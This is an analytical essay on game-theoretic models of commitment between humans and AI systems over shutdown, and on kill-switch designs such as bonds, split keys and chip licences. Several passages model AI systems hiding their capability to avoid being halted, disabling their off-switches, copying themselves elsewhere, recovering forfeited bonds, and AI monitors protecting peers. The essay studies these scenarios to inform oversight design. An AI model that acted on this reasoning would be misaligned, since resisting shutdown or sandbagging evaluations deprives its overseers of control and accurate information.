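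The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose a conflict would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and the humans put their chance of winning at 70 per cent while the AI systems put theirs at 60 per cent. The humans then expect 56 per cent of the benefits from a conflict and the systems expect 48 per cent. No division can give both sides that much, because the shares add up to 104 per cent. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely, since nobody has fought a war of this kind and developers cannot explain how their systems reach decisions. Each side also has reason to bluff, and some people may be certain that humans would win.

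Once a conflict has begun, the two sides need a way to limit it. Schelling observed that enemies often stop at conspicuous boundaries, such as a river or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, without discussing them. He called these focal points. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too. Human enemies can form that expectation because both have cities and civilians to protect. AI systems may have neither, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. A shutdown could go wrong for the same reason if a system could not tell a routine pause from the first step towards deletion.

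Goldstein's remedies follow from these causes. He would measure capabilities better, limit how fast they grow and prevent AI systems from improving other AI systems. To create focal points, he suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster. He would also bring AI systems into democratic institutions and let them trade and own property.

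Limiting growth directly addresses the premise that the subject's position will improve, but it also gives up some of the gains, and someone has to enforce the limit. Better measurement helps when the two sides disagree about the odds, but it does not solve a commitment problem and can make a party act on one sooner. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Similarly, a company that learns that the next version could take 18 will stop sooner than one that is still unsure.

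States have sometimes acted on this reasoning against each other's technology. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, in effect a shutdown by force. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that draws on Fearon, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war as one state gets close to building superintelligent AI.

### Mohseni's model of leverage

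*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares a peaceful bargain with the world before AI, whereas Goldstein compares peace with war. In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. An AI that does not care about humans gives them a share only if it gains by doing so, and that gain depends on the humans' leverage.

Leverage has two sources. One is the AI's dependence on what people supply, such as labour and chips. Let D be the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. The other is the cost that people could impose if bargaining failed. Let C be that cost, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. If humans need a share h of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, an uncaring AI will agree to leave them better off than that only if

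h < D + C

Suppose the AI has made resources three times as productive in human hands, so that h is one third. If the AI's dependence on people, D, is 0.25 and their ability to impose costs on it, C, is 0.15, their leverage is 0.40 and a good agreement is possible. Later the AI can do most human work itself, so D falls to 0.05. People can still destroy as much as before, but the AI now produces ten times as much, so C falls to 0.015. Leverage is then 0.065, and no agreement that the AI would accept leaves humans as well off as before. A working off-switch is part of C, so a system that disables its switch reduces what people can demand in every later negotiation. Mohseni advises preserving the ability to impose costs because it is the only leverage left once dependence has ended.

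Enough leverage makes a good agreement possible but doesn't guarantee one. An AI with all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working or to match what they would get if talks failed, whichever is more. Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of settings, leaving out the losses that humans could impose. A mutually beneficial share existed in 62.3 per cent of them, but an uncaring AI agreed to such a share in only 36.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

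A group also has leverage only if the AI cannot replace it. If several groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Similarly, if a dozen countries could host an AI system, one country's threat to switch it off would do the system little harm, so the countries would have to act together to have much leverage.

### Halting and hiding

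Mohseni then adds a second period. Humans reach an agreement with the AI in the first period and can then halt the transition to a more capable, more independent version. Halting preserves the first agreement. Otherwise, humans bargain again with the AI, which is now in its new position. Humans halt whenever they expect the second agreement to be worse for them. If they would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level, as long as the two sides could still reach an agreement.

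He proves that no wasteful halting occurs if the AI can commit in the first period to a share for the second. Whenever continuing could leave both sides better off than halting, there is a share that both prefer to halting, and the AI gains by committing to it. The company's choice between 5 and 2 is an example. The terms need not be generous, since a system with all the bargaining power could offer the company barely more than 5.

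To decide well when to halt an AI, humans need to know how capable it is. Suppose they would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. Continuing to run is worth 10 to such a system, it loses 1 by hiding its ability, and evaluators catch 30 per cent of the systems that hide. A system that shows its ability gets nothing. One that hides it has a 70 per cent chance of getting 10, which is worth 6 on average after subtracting the 1 lost by hiding. So the system hides its ability whether its intentions are good or bad, and evaluators can't infer its intentions from the concealment.

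Evaluation is less valuable to the humans when some highly capable systems hide their capability. Suppose a weak system gives them a gain of 4, a highly capable one gives them an average loss of 10, and one system in five is highly capable. If every system were honest, they would run only the weak ones and gain 3.2 per system tested. With hiding, 14 per cent of all systems are capable ones that get through, and the gain falls to 1.8. The result requires highly capable systems to be fairly rare, at most about 36 per cent of the total in this example. Otherwise the humans would no longer trust a system just because it looked weak.

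Hiding capability in this way is a form of interference. The holder's readiness to halt therefore gives the subject a reason to offer a binding promise, but also a reason to look harmless. Mohseni advises against making the decision to halt depend on capability alone. If capable systems could keep running by passing a separate, reliable test of their aims, those with good aims would gain by showing what they can do.

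### What the argument assumes

Mohseni proves these results within his model, but he assumes that AI becomes more independent and gains bargaining power as it grows more capable. He also assumes that the relative harm people can do to it falls, while a breakdown harms them more. None of this has to happen. For example, the AI would still need people if new tasks for them kept appearing. For the two-period result, he also treats the AI as a single party with the same values before and after the transition, although developers usually replace one model with another.

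If power shifts slowly, the danger may be smaller. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts between states "exceedingly rare". How much a slow shift helps depends on how much the holder values the future. Suppose the holder has an 80 per cent chance of winning a conflict today but only a 20 per cent chance after the shift, and conflict destroys a fifth of the benefits. Fighting today is then worth 64 per cent of everything there is to divide. If the shift comes in ten years and the holder values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, those ten years alone are worth 65 per cent, so a subject that handed over everything until then could keep the peace. If the holder values each year at 99 per cent of the one before, the ten years are worth only about 10 per cent, and the reduced share it can expect afterwards adds only 33. The holder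 then does better to fight, even though the shift is just as slow. People who run AI systems today already keep nearly everything the systems produce, so the systems have little more to offer them before the shift.

A very strong AI might also have little reason to break terms that require almost nothing of it. Mohseni accepts part of this. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, people would need only 1 per cent of them to be as well off as before, and being able to impose a loss of 2 per cent would be enough to protect that share. He replies that people will still need some land, food and energy, which limits how small their share can get, and that an AI with open-ended goals can use whatever they have. But an AI that could get all it wanted without taking from people would leave them no worse off.

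The objection is weaker for a promise about shutdown, because a working switch can cost the subject everything it values. Mohseni has a separate result for people who value being able to correct the AI and not only what they consume. Suppose the AI has all the bargaining power, and let α be the weight it gives to human welfare, with 1 − α on its own goal. People then end up better off than before AI only if

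α ≥ ρg/(ρg + w)

where ρ is the probability that they would use full control to correct the AI, g is how well its goal is doing under the agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the weight people give to control. With g at 1 and w at 0.5, the required α is 0.17 if people would correct the AI one time in ten and 0.64 if they would do so nine times in ten. The more effective the oversight, the more an AI has to care about people before it will accept it.

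One objection is that good values could make an AI keep its promise when leverage cannot. Mohseni agrees, and argues that eventually nothing else will, but the standard is high. In his example with h at one third, an AI that no longer needs people must give their welfare a weight of at least 0.84 if it produces 10 units of output from all the resources, and 0.998 if it produces 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure the two sides' welfare. The finding that the required weight approaches 1 depends on the assumption that more capable systems always gain more from extra resources. When he dropped that assumption, none of his 16,384 cases required a weight of 0.9 or more.

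Moderately good values can even make commitment problems worse. In a two-period example, Mohseni found wasteful halting in 65 per cent of possible second-period situations when the AI gave no weight to people's welfare, and in 86 per cent when it gave a weight of 0.8. The caring AI gave people such a good first agreement that they had more to lose by continuing. The halting disappeared only when the weight rose above about 0.995.

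Good values also have to survive competition among AI systems. Suppose aligned systems leave 30 per cent of their resources to people, misaligned ones keep everything, and systems that keep more spread faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 25 per cent, which is less than aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems spread. If the monitors are AI systems too, the penalty also weakens as more of them are misaligned. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Developers can also counteract the spread by retiring misaligned systems, which he counts as a penalty, but they have to recognise them first.

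### Committing while the holder can still stop

Mohseni advises people to build commitment devices while they can still halt the transition, because the terms of a device also depend on bargaining. Today the company in the opening example can refuse any promise worth less than 5, since it can get 5 by stopping. Once the more capable version is running, the company can count on only 2, and a device agreed then might guarantee only that 2, which is at least 3 less than the company could get by agreeing to one now.

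The company's position today depends on what stopping is worth to it. If its competitors would carry on and take its customers, stopping might be worth 1 instead of 5. The company would then continue and accept 2, and the system would not have to promise anything. Developers who could all stop together could ask for more than any of them could alone.

Committing early also means fixing terms before anyone knows how much there will be to divide. The promise of 8 suits a total of 20. If continuing produced only 9, the promise would leave the system with 1, giving it a strong motive to escape. A promise of 40 per cent of the total would reduce that risk, but it would give the company only 3.6, less than it could have had by stopping.

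Better terms don't help if the commitment device stops working. Mohseni notes that such a device has to bind a party that may later be able to outwit its enforcers. It may also have to bind a different party, if the company replaces its current system with a new model. A promise that relied on the old model's character may then no longer hold, but a deposit that the new model would also forfeit, or a lock that it also couldn't open, might still work.

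## Giving the party that can be shut down something to lose

A tenant who has paid a deposit has a reason to look after the flat while the landlord is away. The party that can be shut down can make a similar commitment by posting a bond, something it values and will forfeit if it interferes with the shutdown mechanism. It could still interfere, but it would lose more than it gained.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, called such stakes hostages and examined how they support trade. He described a credible commitment as a reciprocal act that safeguards a relationship, and a credible threat as a one-sided attempt to gain an advantage. Both mostly involve irreversible, specialised investments. For example, a manufacturer might pay for machinery that its supplier can use only for that manufacturer's orders. The manufacturer would lose most of that money if it switched suppliers, so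 the supplier can expect it to stay.

A survey of this research, *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, uses the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to trust another who could gain by abusing that trust. If the second player posts a hostage that it would forfeit by abusing the trust, it no longer gains from abuse, and the first player can safely trust it. An operator deciding how much access to give an AI system is in the first player's position. A forfeited hostage can also compensate the injured party, but a holder that keeps the hostage after a breach has a motive to allege one. The best hostage is therefore worth a lot to the party that posts it and little to the holder.

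### How large the bond must be

Let G be what the subject gains by interfering, q the probability that the holder detects it, and B the value that the subject places on its bond. Interference costs the subject qB on average, so the bond deters it if

qB ≥ G

If G is 100 and q is 0.8, the bond must be worth at least 125 to the subject.

A subject that can tamper with its off-switch may also be able to get its bond back, perhaps by breaking into the account that holds it. If it succeeds with probability s, independently of whether the holder detects the interference, the condition becomes

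q(1 − s)B ≥ G

The bond must be worth 250 when s is 0.5 and 1,250 when s is 0.9. If the subject can always recover its bond, no bond is large enough.

The subject must also expect to keep the bond if it leaves the switch alone. If false alarms would cost it the bond with probability f even then, interfering raises its risk of losing the bond by only q − f. The condition is then (q − f)B ≥ G, provided the subject cannot recover the bond. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent raises the required bond from 125 to about 133. If f is as high as q, the bond has no effect. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a similar point about legal penalties, which cannot deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it.

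The bond has to match what the subject gains by interfering, rather than the harm it does. A system that disables its off-switch may do no damage, in which case a fine equal to the damage would be zero. Salib and Goldstein therefore want courts to base an AI's penalty on how far the violation helped it towards a position in which nobody could govern it.

A new system owns nothing, so it would have to build up its bond from earnings. If it paid in 10 a month and the holder detected 80 per cent of interference, the balance after five months would be 50, enough to deter interference that would gain the system up to 40. The operator could widen the system's access as the balance grew, keeping the possible gain from interference within the amount the bond could deter.

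### Continuing relationships

A subject that expects a relationship to continue has something to lose even without a bond. Suppose it gets 3 in every round in which both sides keep an agreement. It can get 5 in one round by breaking the agreement, but the other side then stops cooperating and the subject gets 1 in every later round. If it values each round at γ times the one before, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − γ) and breaking it is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Keeping it is at least as good if

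γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the subject gets 30 by keeping the agreement and 14 by breaking it, but if γ is 0.4, it gets 5 by keeping it and about 5.7 by breaking it. A chance that the relationship will end regardless of what the subject does has the same effect as impatience. A system with a γ of 0.9 and a 50 per cent chance of being retired after each round behaves as if γ were 0.45, so it breaks the agreement.

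The subject may also have a reputation to lose. The sociologist Werner Raub describes research on networks in which people share information. If a subject has four partners and all of them stop cooperating when it cheats one, it keeps its agreements as long as γ is at least 0.2. But if it can cheat all four at once, the threshold returns to 0.5. Disabling an off-switch may be like cheating all the partners at once, since it can weaken everyone who relied on the switch.

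These calculations assume that the other side can still punish a breach. After disabling its switch and copying itself to servers elsewhere, a system might get 4 in every later round instead of 1. With γ at 0.9, breaking the agreement is then worth 5 + 36 = 41, compared with 30 for keeping it. Patience, which made the subject trustworthy before, now gives it more reason to interfere, because a patient subject gives more weight to the later rounds. With γ at 0.99, breaking the agreement is worth 401, compared with 300 for keeping it.

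The risk of failure and dependence on its partner could still restrain the system. If a failed attempt leaves it with 1 in every later round, a system with γ at 0.9 keeps the agreement as long as its chance of success is below about 59 per cent. If the system would get only 2 a round on its own, breaking the agreement is worth 23, so it does better to keep it even if the attempt is certain to succeed. Nobody has to punish the system in that case, because breaking the agreement ends the trade.

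### Salib and Goldstein's game

"AI Rights for Human Safety" relies on this last possibility. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein consider much the same AIs as Goldstein did in his work on war, moderately powerful ones whose goals conflict with people's. Their game has two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack the other or ignore it, with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
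| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A human attack includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. Attacking gets the AIs 1,000 instead of 0 if the humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the humans hold back. The AIs therefore do better to attack in either case, and so do the humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

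The result depends on how the payoffs are ranked. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker takes everything that survives, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that conflict destroys the most when both sides attack. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

A law against deleting AIs does not reliably solve the dilemma. Salib and Goldstein consider a version in which humans still make AIs work for them but treat them somewhat better, so that AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs then do better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by exploiting AIs than by leaving them alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only 3,999 to share with AIs. AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone, so no division satisfies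 both.

A contract between the two sides not to attack each other could not be enforced against an AI that broke it successfully, because there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs be able to make ordinary contracts, such as an exchange of computing time for a vaccine, which are small enough for courts to enforce. AIs would also need the right to own property, so that nobody could confiscate what they earned, and the right to sue people who damaged them.

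In a model of trade between people and AIs, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, a side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent. As long as both sides expect trade to continue and people to honour the AIs' rights, each does better by trading than by attacking a partner that trades.

### How much trade it takes

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each side values an exchange at 0.999 times the one before, all future trade is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, and no number of exchanges can match 5,000. Trade is worth at least 5,000 only if this factor, γ, is at least 0.9994. With one exchange a day, that means valuing a reward a year away at about 80 per cent of an immediate one, and with one exchange a month, about 99 per cent.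 The volume of trade per year therefore matters more than the number of exchanges.

They note that peace requires a game with no fixed last round. Just before a known end date, neither side has future trade to lose, and AI companies regularly retire their models. In a three-round example in their appendix, peace seems to survive a fixed end, because trading throughout earns each side 12 while attacking earns 10 in total. But that total leaves out what the attacker has already earned, so a side that had traded for two rounds and kept its 8 would end with 18 by attacking in the third. The model also holds the gain from attacking constant, but in practice trade would make both sides richer and give an attacker more to seize.

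Even in their model, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. If V is the total value of continued trade to each side, trading is the better choice only for a side that puts the probability that the other will trade at

1,000/(V − 4,000)

or higher. At a V of 5,001 this is 99.9 per cent. It falls to 50 per cent at 6,000 and to about 17 per cent at 10,000. Trade that is only slightly better than conquest therefore requires almost complete trust.

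Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Neither finding concerns a party that could remove the other in a single act.

Trade also deters an attack only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell even if AIs became better than people at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it. An AI that is short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for something more valuable. But if it is short of energy, it gains by taking the energy that people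 need to live. Mohseni represents the same danger as a fall in a measure of dependence.

### The AIs that the argument leaves out

The argument does not apply to AIs with very low or very high power. Low-power systems are those that people can reliably control, and Salib and Goldstein put current systems in this group. Such a system gains nothing by attacking because it would probably fail. High-power systems could easily overwhelm people and need nothing from them, so they have nothing to lose by attacking.

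Rights could also help a moderately powerful system become a highly powerful one, since it could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore bar AIs from buying weapons and from improving themselves without human oversight, and require them to disclose how they use computing power. They would also deny AIs a general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

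Their game is also limited as a guide to off-switches because it treats shutting the AIs down as an attack, and humans keep the peace by leaving them running. A commitment not to interfere has to hold when the party with the switch uses it. Salib and Goldstein do see a use for a switch that might fail, because the chance that it would work gives AIs more to lose by attacking people. But trade gives a system less reason to accept a permanent shutdown, which would end the trade too.

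### More than two parties

The company that owns a system, rather than humanity as a whole, usually decides whether to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein point out that the company gets the benefit of a shutdown while many other people share the risk of retaliation. Suppose trade with a system is worth 6,000 to people in general, of which its owner gets 300, and the owner could make 500 by replacing it. The owner will then replace it, even though people as a whole lose. A system that foresees this has little reason to leave the owner's shutdown switch alone, however much it trades with everyone else.

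Rival companies can make peace easier or harder. A system that can run only on its owner's servers might get 2,000 instead of 5,000 by overpowering the owner. The owner might also get only 2,000 by shutting the system down, because customers would move to a rival. If the other payoffs are unchanged, each side then does better to hold back when it expects the other to do so. This makes peace possible, though mutual attack is still an equilibrium. But if a rival offers to host the system, overpowering the owner may be worth 5,000 again. The system then does better to attack whatever the owner does, and an owner that foresees this will attack too.

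### What an AI system could forfeit

The most obvious thing an AI system can lose is its continued operation. The threat of losing it may deter the system from tampering with its shutdown switch months before anyone wants to use the switch. But once the switch's holder has ordered a permanent shutdown, the system will stop running even if it complies, so threatening to stop it for resisting adds nothing. To give the system a reason to comply with that order, the stake must be something it keeps after shutdown.

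Resources could meet this condition if someone else can use them for the system's purposes. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could earn computing time, which a custodian could use to continue the search after the system had shut down without resisting. The real stake would then be progress on the system's goal. This would not work for a system that wanted to discover the primes itself.

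The holder could also promise to preserve a system that complies, by storing the numbers that make up the model, and to delete one that resists. Storage costs the holder little, and the stored copy may be worth a lot to the system, depending on how likely anyone is to run it again. If a restart would be worth 1,000 to the system but it expects only a 1 per cent chance of being restarted, preservation is worth 10. If the holder detects resistance 80 per cent of the time, the threat of deletion would deter the system only when it stands to gain no more than 8 by resisting.

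Copying weakens most of these stakes. If a system cares about its goal and not about any particular copy of itself, it loses little when one copy is deleted and others continue the work. A copy due for deletion could disable the switch to benefit the rest. Salib and Goldstein treat copies as a single actor if they share a goal and can coordinate, which suggests that all of them should forfeit a common bond if any one interferes.

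A drawback of a common bond is that one copy's malfunction can forfeit it for all the others. If each of 100 copies has a 1 per cent chance of such a malfunction, there is a 63 per cent chance that the other 99 will lose the bond however the remaining copy behaves. That copy's good behaviour therefore saves the bond in only 37 per cent of cases, so a bond that would otherwise need to be worth 125 must be worth about 338.

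Retraining can make a stake worthless even if the stake itself stays intact. If developers retrain the prime-finding system to pursue a different goal, the threat of losing computing time set aside for primes no longer deters it. Replacing the system with a new model can have the same effect.

Operators would also have to find out what a system values, and the system has a reason to mislead them. It could claim to value something it would not mind losing. Operators could test the claim by watching what the system gives up to keep that thing, but a system that recognised the test could behave as if the claim were true.

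### The custodian and the detector

A custodian has to hold the stake where the subject cannot reach it. A system that runs a company's overnight jobs could probably reach a bond on the company's own servers. Dividing control among several custodians can help. If the subject has a 50 per cent chance of subverting any one custodian, and three must agree to release the bond, its chance of recovering the bond falls to 12.5 per cent and the required bond falls from 250 to about 143. This assumes that the custodians fail independently. If all three use the same software and share its flaws, the subject's chance is still 50 per cent.

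Salib and Goldstein suggest creating a stake that would not depend on a custodian's judgement by building a "dead hand", a device that would cripple production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. AIs might lose more from this than people would, because people do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. The device would have to survive the attack it was meant to deter, and a false alarm could destroy the AI chip industry.

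Detection has to work without the subject's cooperation. Records that the subject can edit are poor evidence of its conduct, and an AI monitor may not report interference, since models in the peer-preservation experiments protected one another. If a monitor notices 80 per cent of interference but reports only half of what it notices, the probability that interference is reported, q, falls to 0.4 and the required bond doubles to 250.

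A more capable subject is likely to be better at hiding interference and at recovering its bond. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and s rises from 0 to 0.5, the required bond rises from 125 to 500, even if the subject gains no more from interfering.

A bond may be easier to protect than an off-switch, because a custodian with no connection to the system can keep the bond, while part of any shutdown mechanism has to reach the servers where the system runs. If the party holding the off-switch could protect it equally well, the bond would be unnecessary.

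## Taking away the ability to interfere

A system that runs a company's overnight jobs might be able to edit the script that shuts it down. Its operators could ask it to post a bond, or they could move the script to a machine it can't access. If the system accepts the move and the operators can verify that it has kept no other access, it has made a commitment by incapacity. Whether it later wants to interfere matters less, because it has given up the means to do so.

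Unlike a bond, which penalises interference, a lock makes interference less likely to succeed. The difference matters most once the holder has ordered a shutdown. Until then, a selfish system that interferes risks its continued operation, so a low chance of escape is enough to make it comply. After an order for permanent shutdown, even a 1 per cent chance of escape is better than none, so the lock has to stop the system rather than deter it, unless the system also has a stake that survives its shutdown.

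A lock also binds a successor model that doesn't care about the old model's bond, but it has to cover every part of the shutdown mechanism. Moving the shutdown script protects the device that carries out a shutdown order, but not the records that would prompt an engineer to give one.

### Where a stop can be installed

In November 2026 Feldgoise and colleagues published an analysis for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, that sorts AI kill switches by level, from the hardware up to the software through which a system acts. At each level a stop can be narrow or blunt. A network operator can block one address or cut off many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, list who would have to act at each stage of an escalating response. Together, the two analyses suggest roughly this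 picture:

| Place | Who can stop the system there | What else may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The data centre's operator or, in proposed designs, whoever issues the chip's licence | Other work on the same chip |
| Data centre | Its operator, or the electricity utility | Every customer in the building |
| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's operator | Anything from one address to all traffic |
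| Cloud account | The cloud provider | Everything the customer runs on that account |
| Model access | The developer, or another firm that serves the model | One customer's work, or everyone's |
| Agent software | The firm that runs the agent | Usually only that agent and its helpers |

The right level depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or withdrawing model access could stop a malicious customer, but stopping an agent that had escaped without its operator's knowledge might require several broader measures at once.

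A shutdown can be limited to certain users only if someone has prepared for it. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that the United States government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Claude Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate American users from the rest, so it had to cut off everyone. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that using a switch too readily could itself cause economic harm.

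Stopping one model may also leave the agent running. An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, compares the model to an actor with an understudy, because a harness can switch to another company's model. So the commitment has to cover the harness too.

Colgan and colleagues call cutting a data centre's electricity a weak backstop. On-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. American officials also have no lawful way to cut the power quickly, and if the firms involved won't act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

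### Keys that several parties hold

If one party controls the switch, the subject has to deceive, persuade or coerce only that party. Splitting control makes this harder. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret using geometry. Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each of three people one point on it as their share: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone can't find the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

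Rebuilding the secret puts the whole key in one place, where someone could steal it. Alternatively, each party can sign the order with its own key, and the device acts once it counts enough valid signatures.

Suppose a developer, a government regulator and an independent laboratory each hold one key to a model's off-switch, and the switch acts on a stop order signed with any two keys. Blocking a stop takes two refusals, because if only one party refuses, the other two can still sign. The developer therefore has no veto, and neither does a model that has gained control of the developer's key.

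The three could instead require two signatures to keep the model running. It would again take two parties to force a stop, this time by withholding their signatures, and two to block one. The difference appears when nobody answers. If a network failure cuts off two of the parties, the model keeps running under the first rule and stops under the second. Requiring all three signatures changes the balance of power completely:

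| Rule | Fewest parties that can force a stop | Fewest that can block one |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three must order a stop | 2 | 2 |
| All three must order a stop | 3 | 1 |
| Two of three must renew permission | 2 | 2 |
| All three must renew permission | 1 | 3 |

If each party is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a stop order that needs two of the three signatures fails 2.8 per cent of the time, and one that needs all three fails 27 per cent. These figures hold only if the parties are separate in practice as well as formally. If the laboratory relies on the government for its funding, the government may in effect control two signatures, and could then force or block a stop by itself.

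Nuclear weapons are the best-known precedent. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks, known as permissive action links, to weapons stationed in Europe. Troops could guard and carry a weapon but could not detonate it without a code held elsewhere. American missile crews also need two officers to turn their keys together. Both arrangements guard against unauthorised use, so if a code goes missing or an officer refuses, the weapon stays unused. But if shutting down an AI system required two keys, a missing key would leave the system running. A closer equivalent of a weapons lock is a rule that the system can run only with permission from outside. The comparison is still imperfect because an AI system, unlike a warhead, might try to bypass its own lock.

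Jointly held keys are also routine in civilian life. For example, using the master key that protects the internet's domain name system requires at least three of a site's seven keyholders. Split control is the most mature device here, but its track record is in guarding keys and weapons, not in stopping AI systems.

### Permission that expires

A dead man's switch stops a machine when its operator lets go. An AI system with such a switch runs only as long as it keeps receiving fresh permission. Mark Nitzberg told Hall that each chip in a data centre could require a message every minute and stop working if none came. The main reason for this design, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline or in an unknown place.

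*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a licensing scheme that would run in a chip's firmware, its built-in software. A regulator issues a licence, a small file that identifies the chip, carries a serial number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip checks the signature, and checks the serial number so that nobody can reuse a licence. It then counts its cycles and halts when it reaches the limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder option in which the chip slows down when its licence expires.

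Petrie worries that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat firmware at a single point. He would build thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each responsible for a simple operation the chip needs. Whenever the chip is switched on, a block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, who signs a licence valid only for that number. The block verifies the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its operation. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

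Such a switch stops a chip only when its remaining permission runs out. With daily licences, a chip in constant use could run for up to 24 hours after the authoriser decided to stop it. With Nitzberg's interval it would run for a minute at most, but a two-minute network failure would stop every chip in the data centre. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, to allow time to restore communications. The firmware proposal would ideally let a chip store several licences to avoid needless interruptions, but a chip with a week's worth could run for another week. Expiring permission is therefore better suited to stopping a stolen chip or a state that has broken an agreement than an agent that could do serious harm within the hour.

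### Limits built into the chip

A licence only controls whether a chip runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could also limit what the chip runs. The device would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, and all data and instructions going in or out would pass through that processor. The second processor could report on the chip's use, for example by certifying that a model took less than a given amount of computing to train. It could also enforce rules, such as by halting any training run that exceeds a set size without approval.

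Two features would make the arrangement hard to leave. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys inside and can also destroy the chip. The second processor needs an update about every three months and blocks the chip without one. If the agreed group of states has to sign each update, no state can change the rules alone.

This matters when a strong state makes a promise to a weak one. Petrie and colleagues argue that even the most powerful states could not easily abandon such an agreement on their own, so smaller states could trust it further into the future. But they acknowledge that a state that makes its own chips could gradually leave by producing new ones without the device. If its stock of chips doubles every year, half of its chips could lack the device a year after it changed production. The device therefore delays a breach by the strongest states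 but does not rule it out.

None of this hardware is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies 20 mechanisms and finds that most of the highly feasible ones support monitoring or administrative enforcement, while hardware off-switches are still at the research stage. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible but expect it to take several years. The Indian Express (2026) reports that changing chip designs without harming performance could also take several years.

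### Revealing interference instead of preventing it

A seal on a cabinet door reveals entry but does not prevent it. An inspector photographs the seal's unique pattern, such as random scratches in a metal cap, and compares it at the next visit. Anyone who opens the door has to break the seal and cannot reproduce the pattern on a new one. Nuclear inspectors have relied on seals for decades, but Petrie and colleagues still list methods for making AI chips already in use tamper-evident among the research they recommend.

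Records can have the same property. If each entry in a log includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, and an outside party keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, any later change to an old entry will show. The method does not expose an event that nobody recorded.

Location checks reveal interference remotely. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

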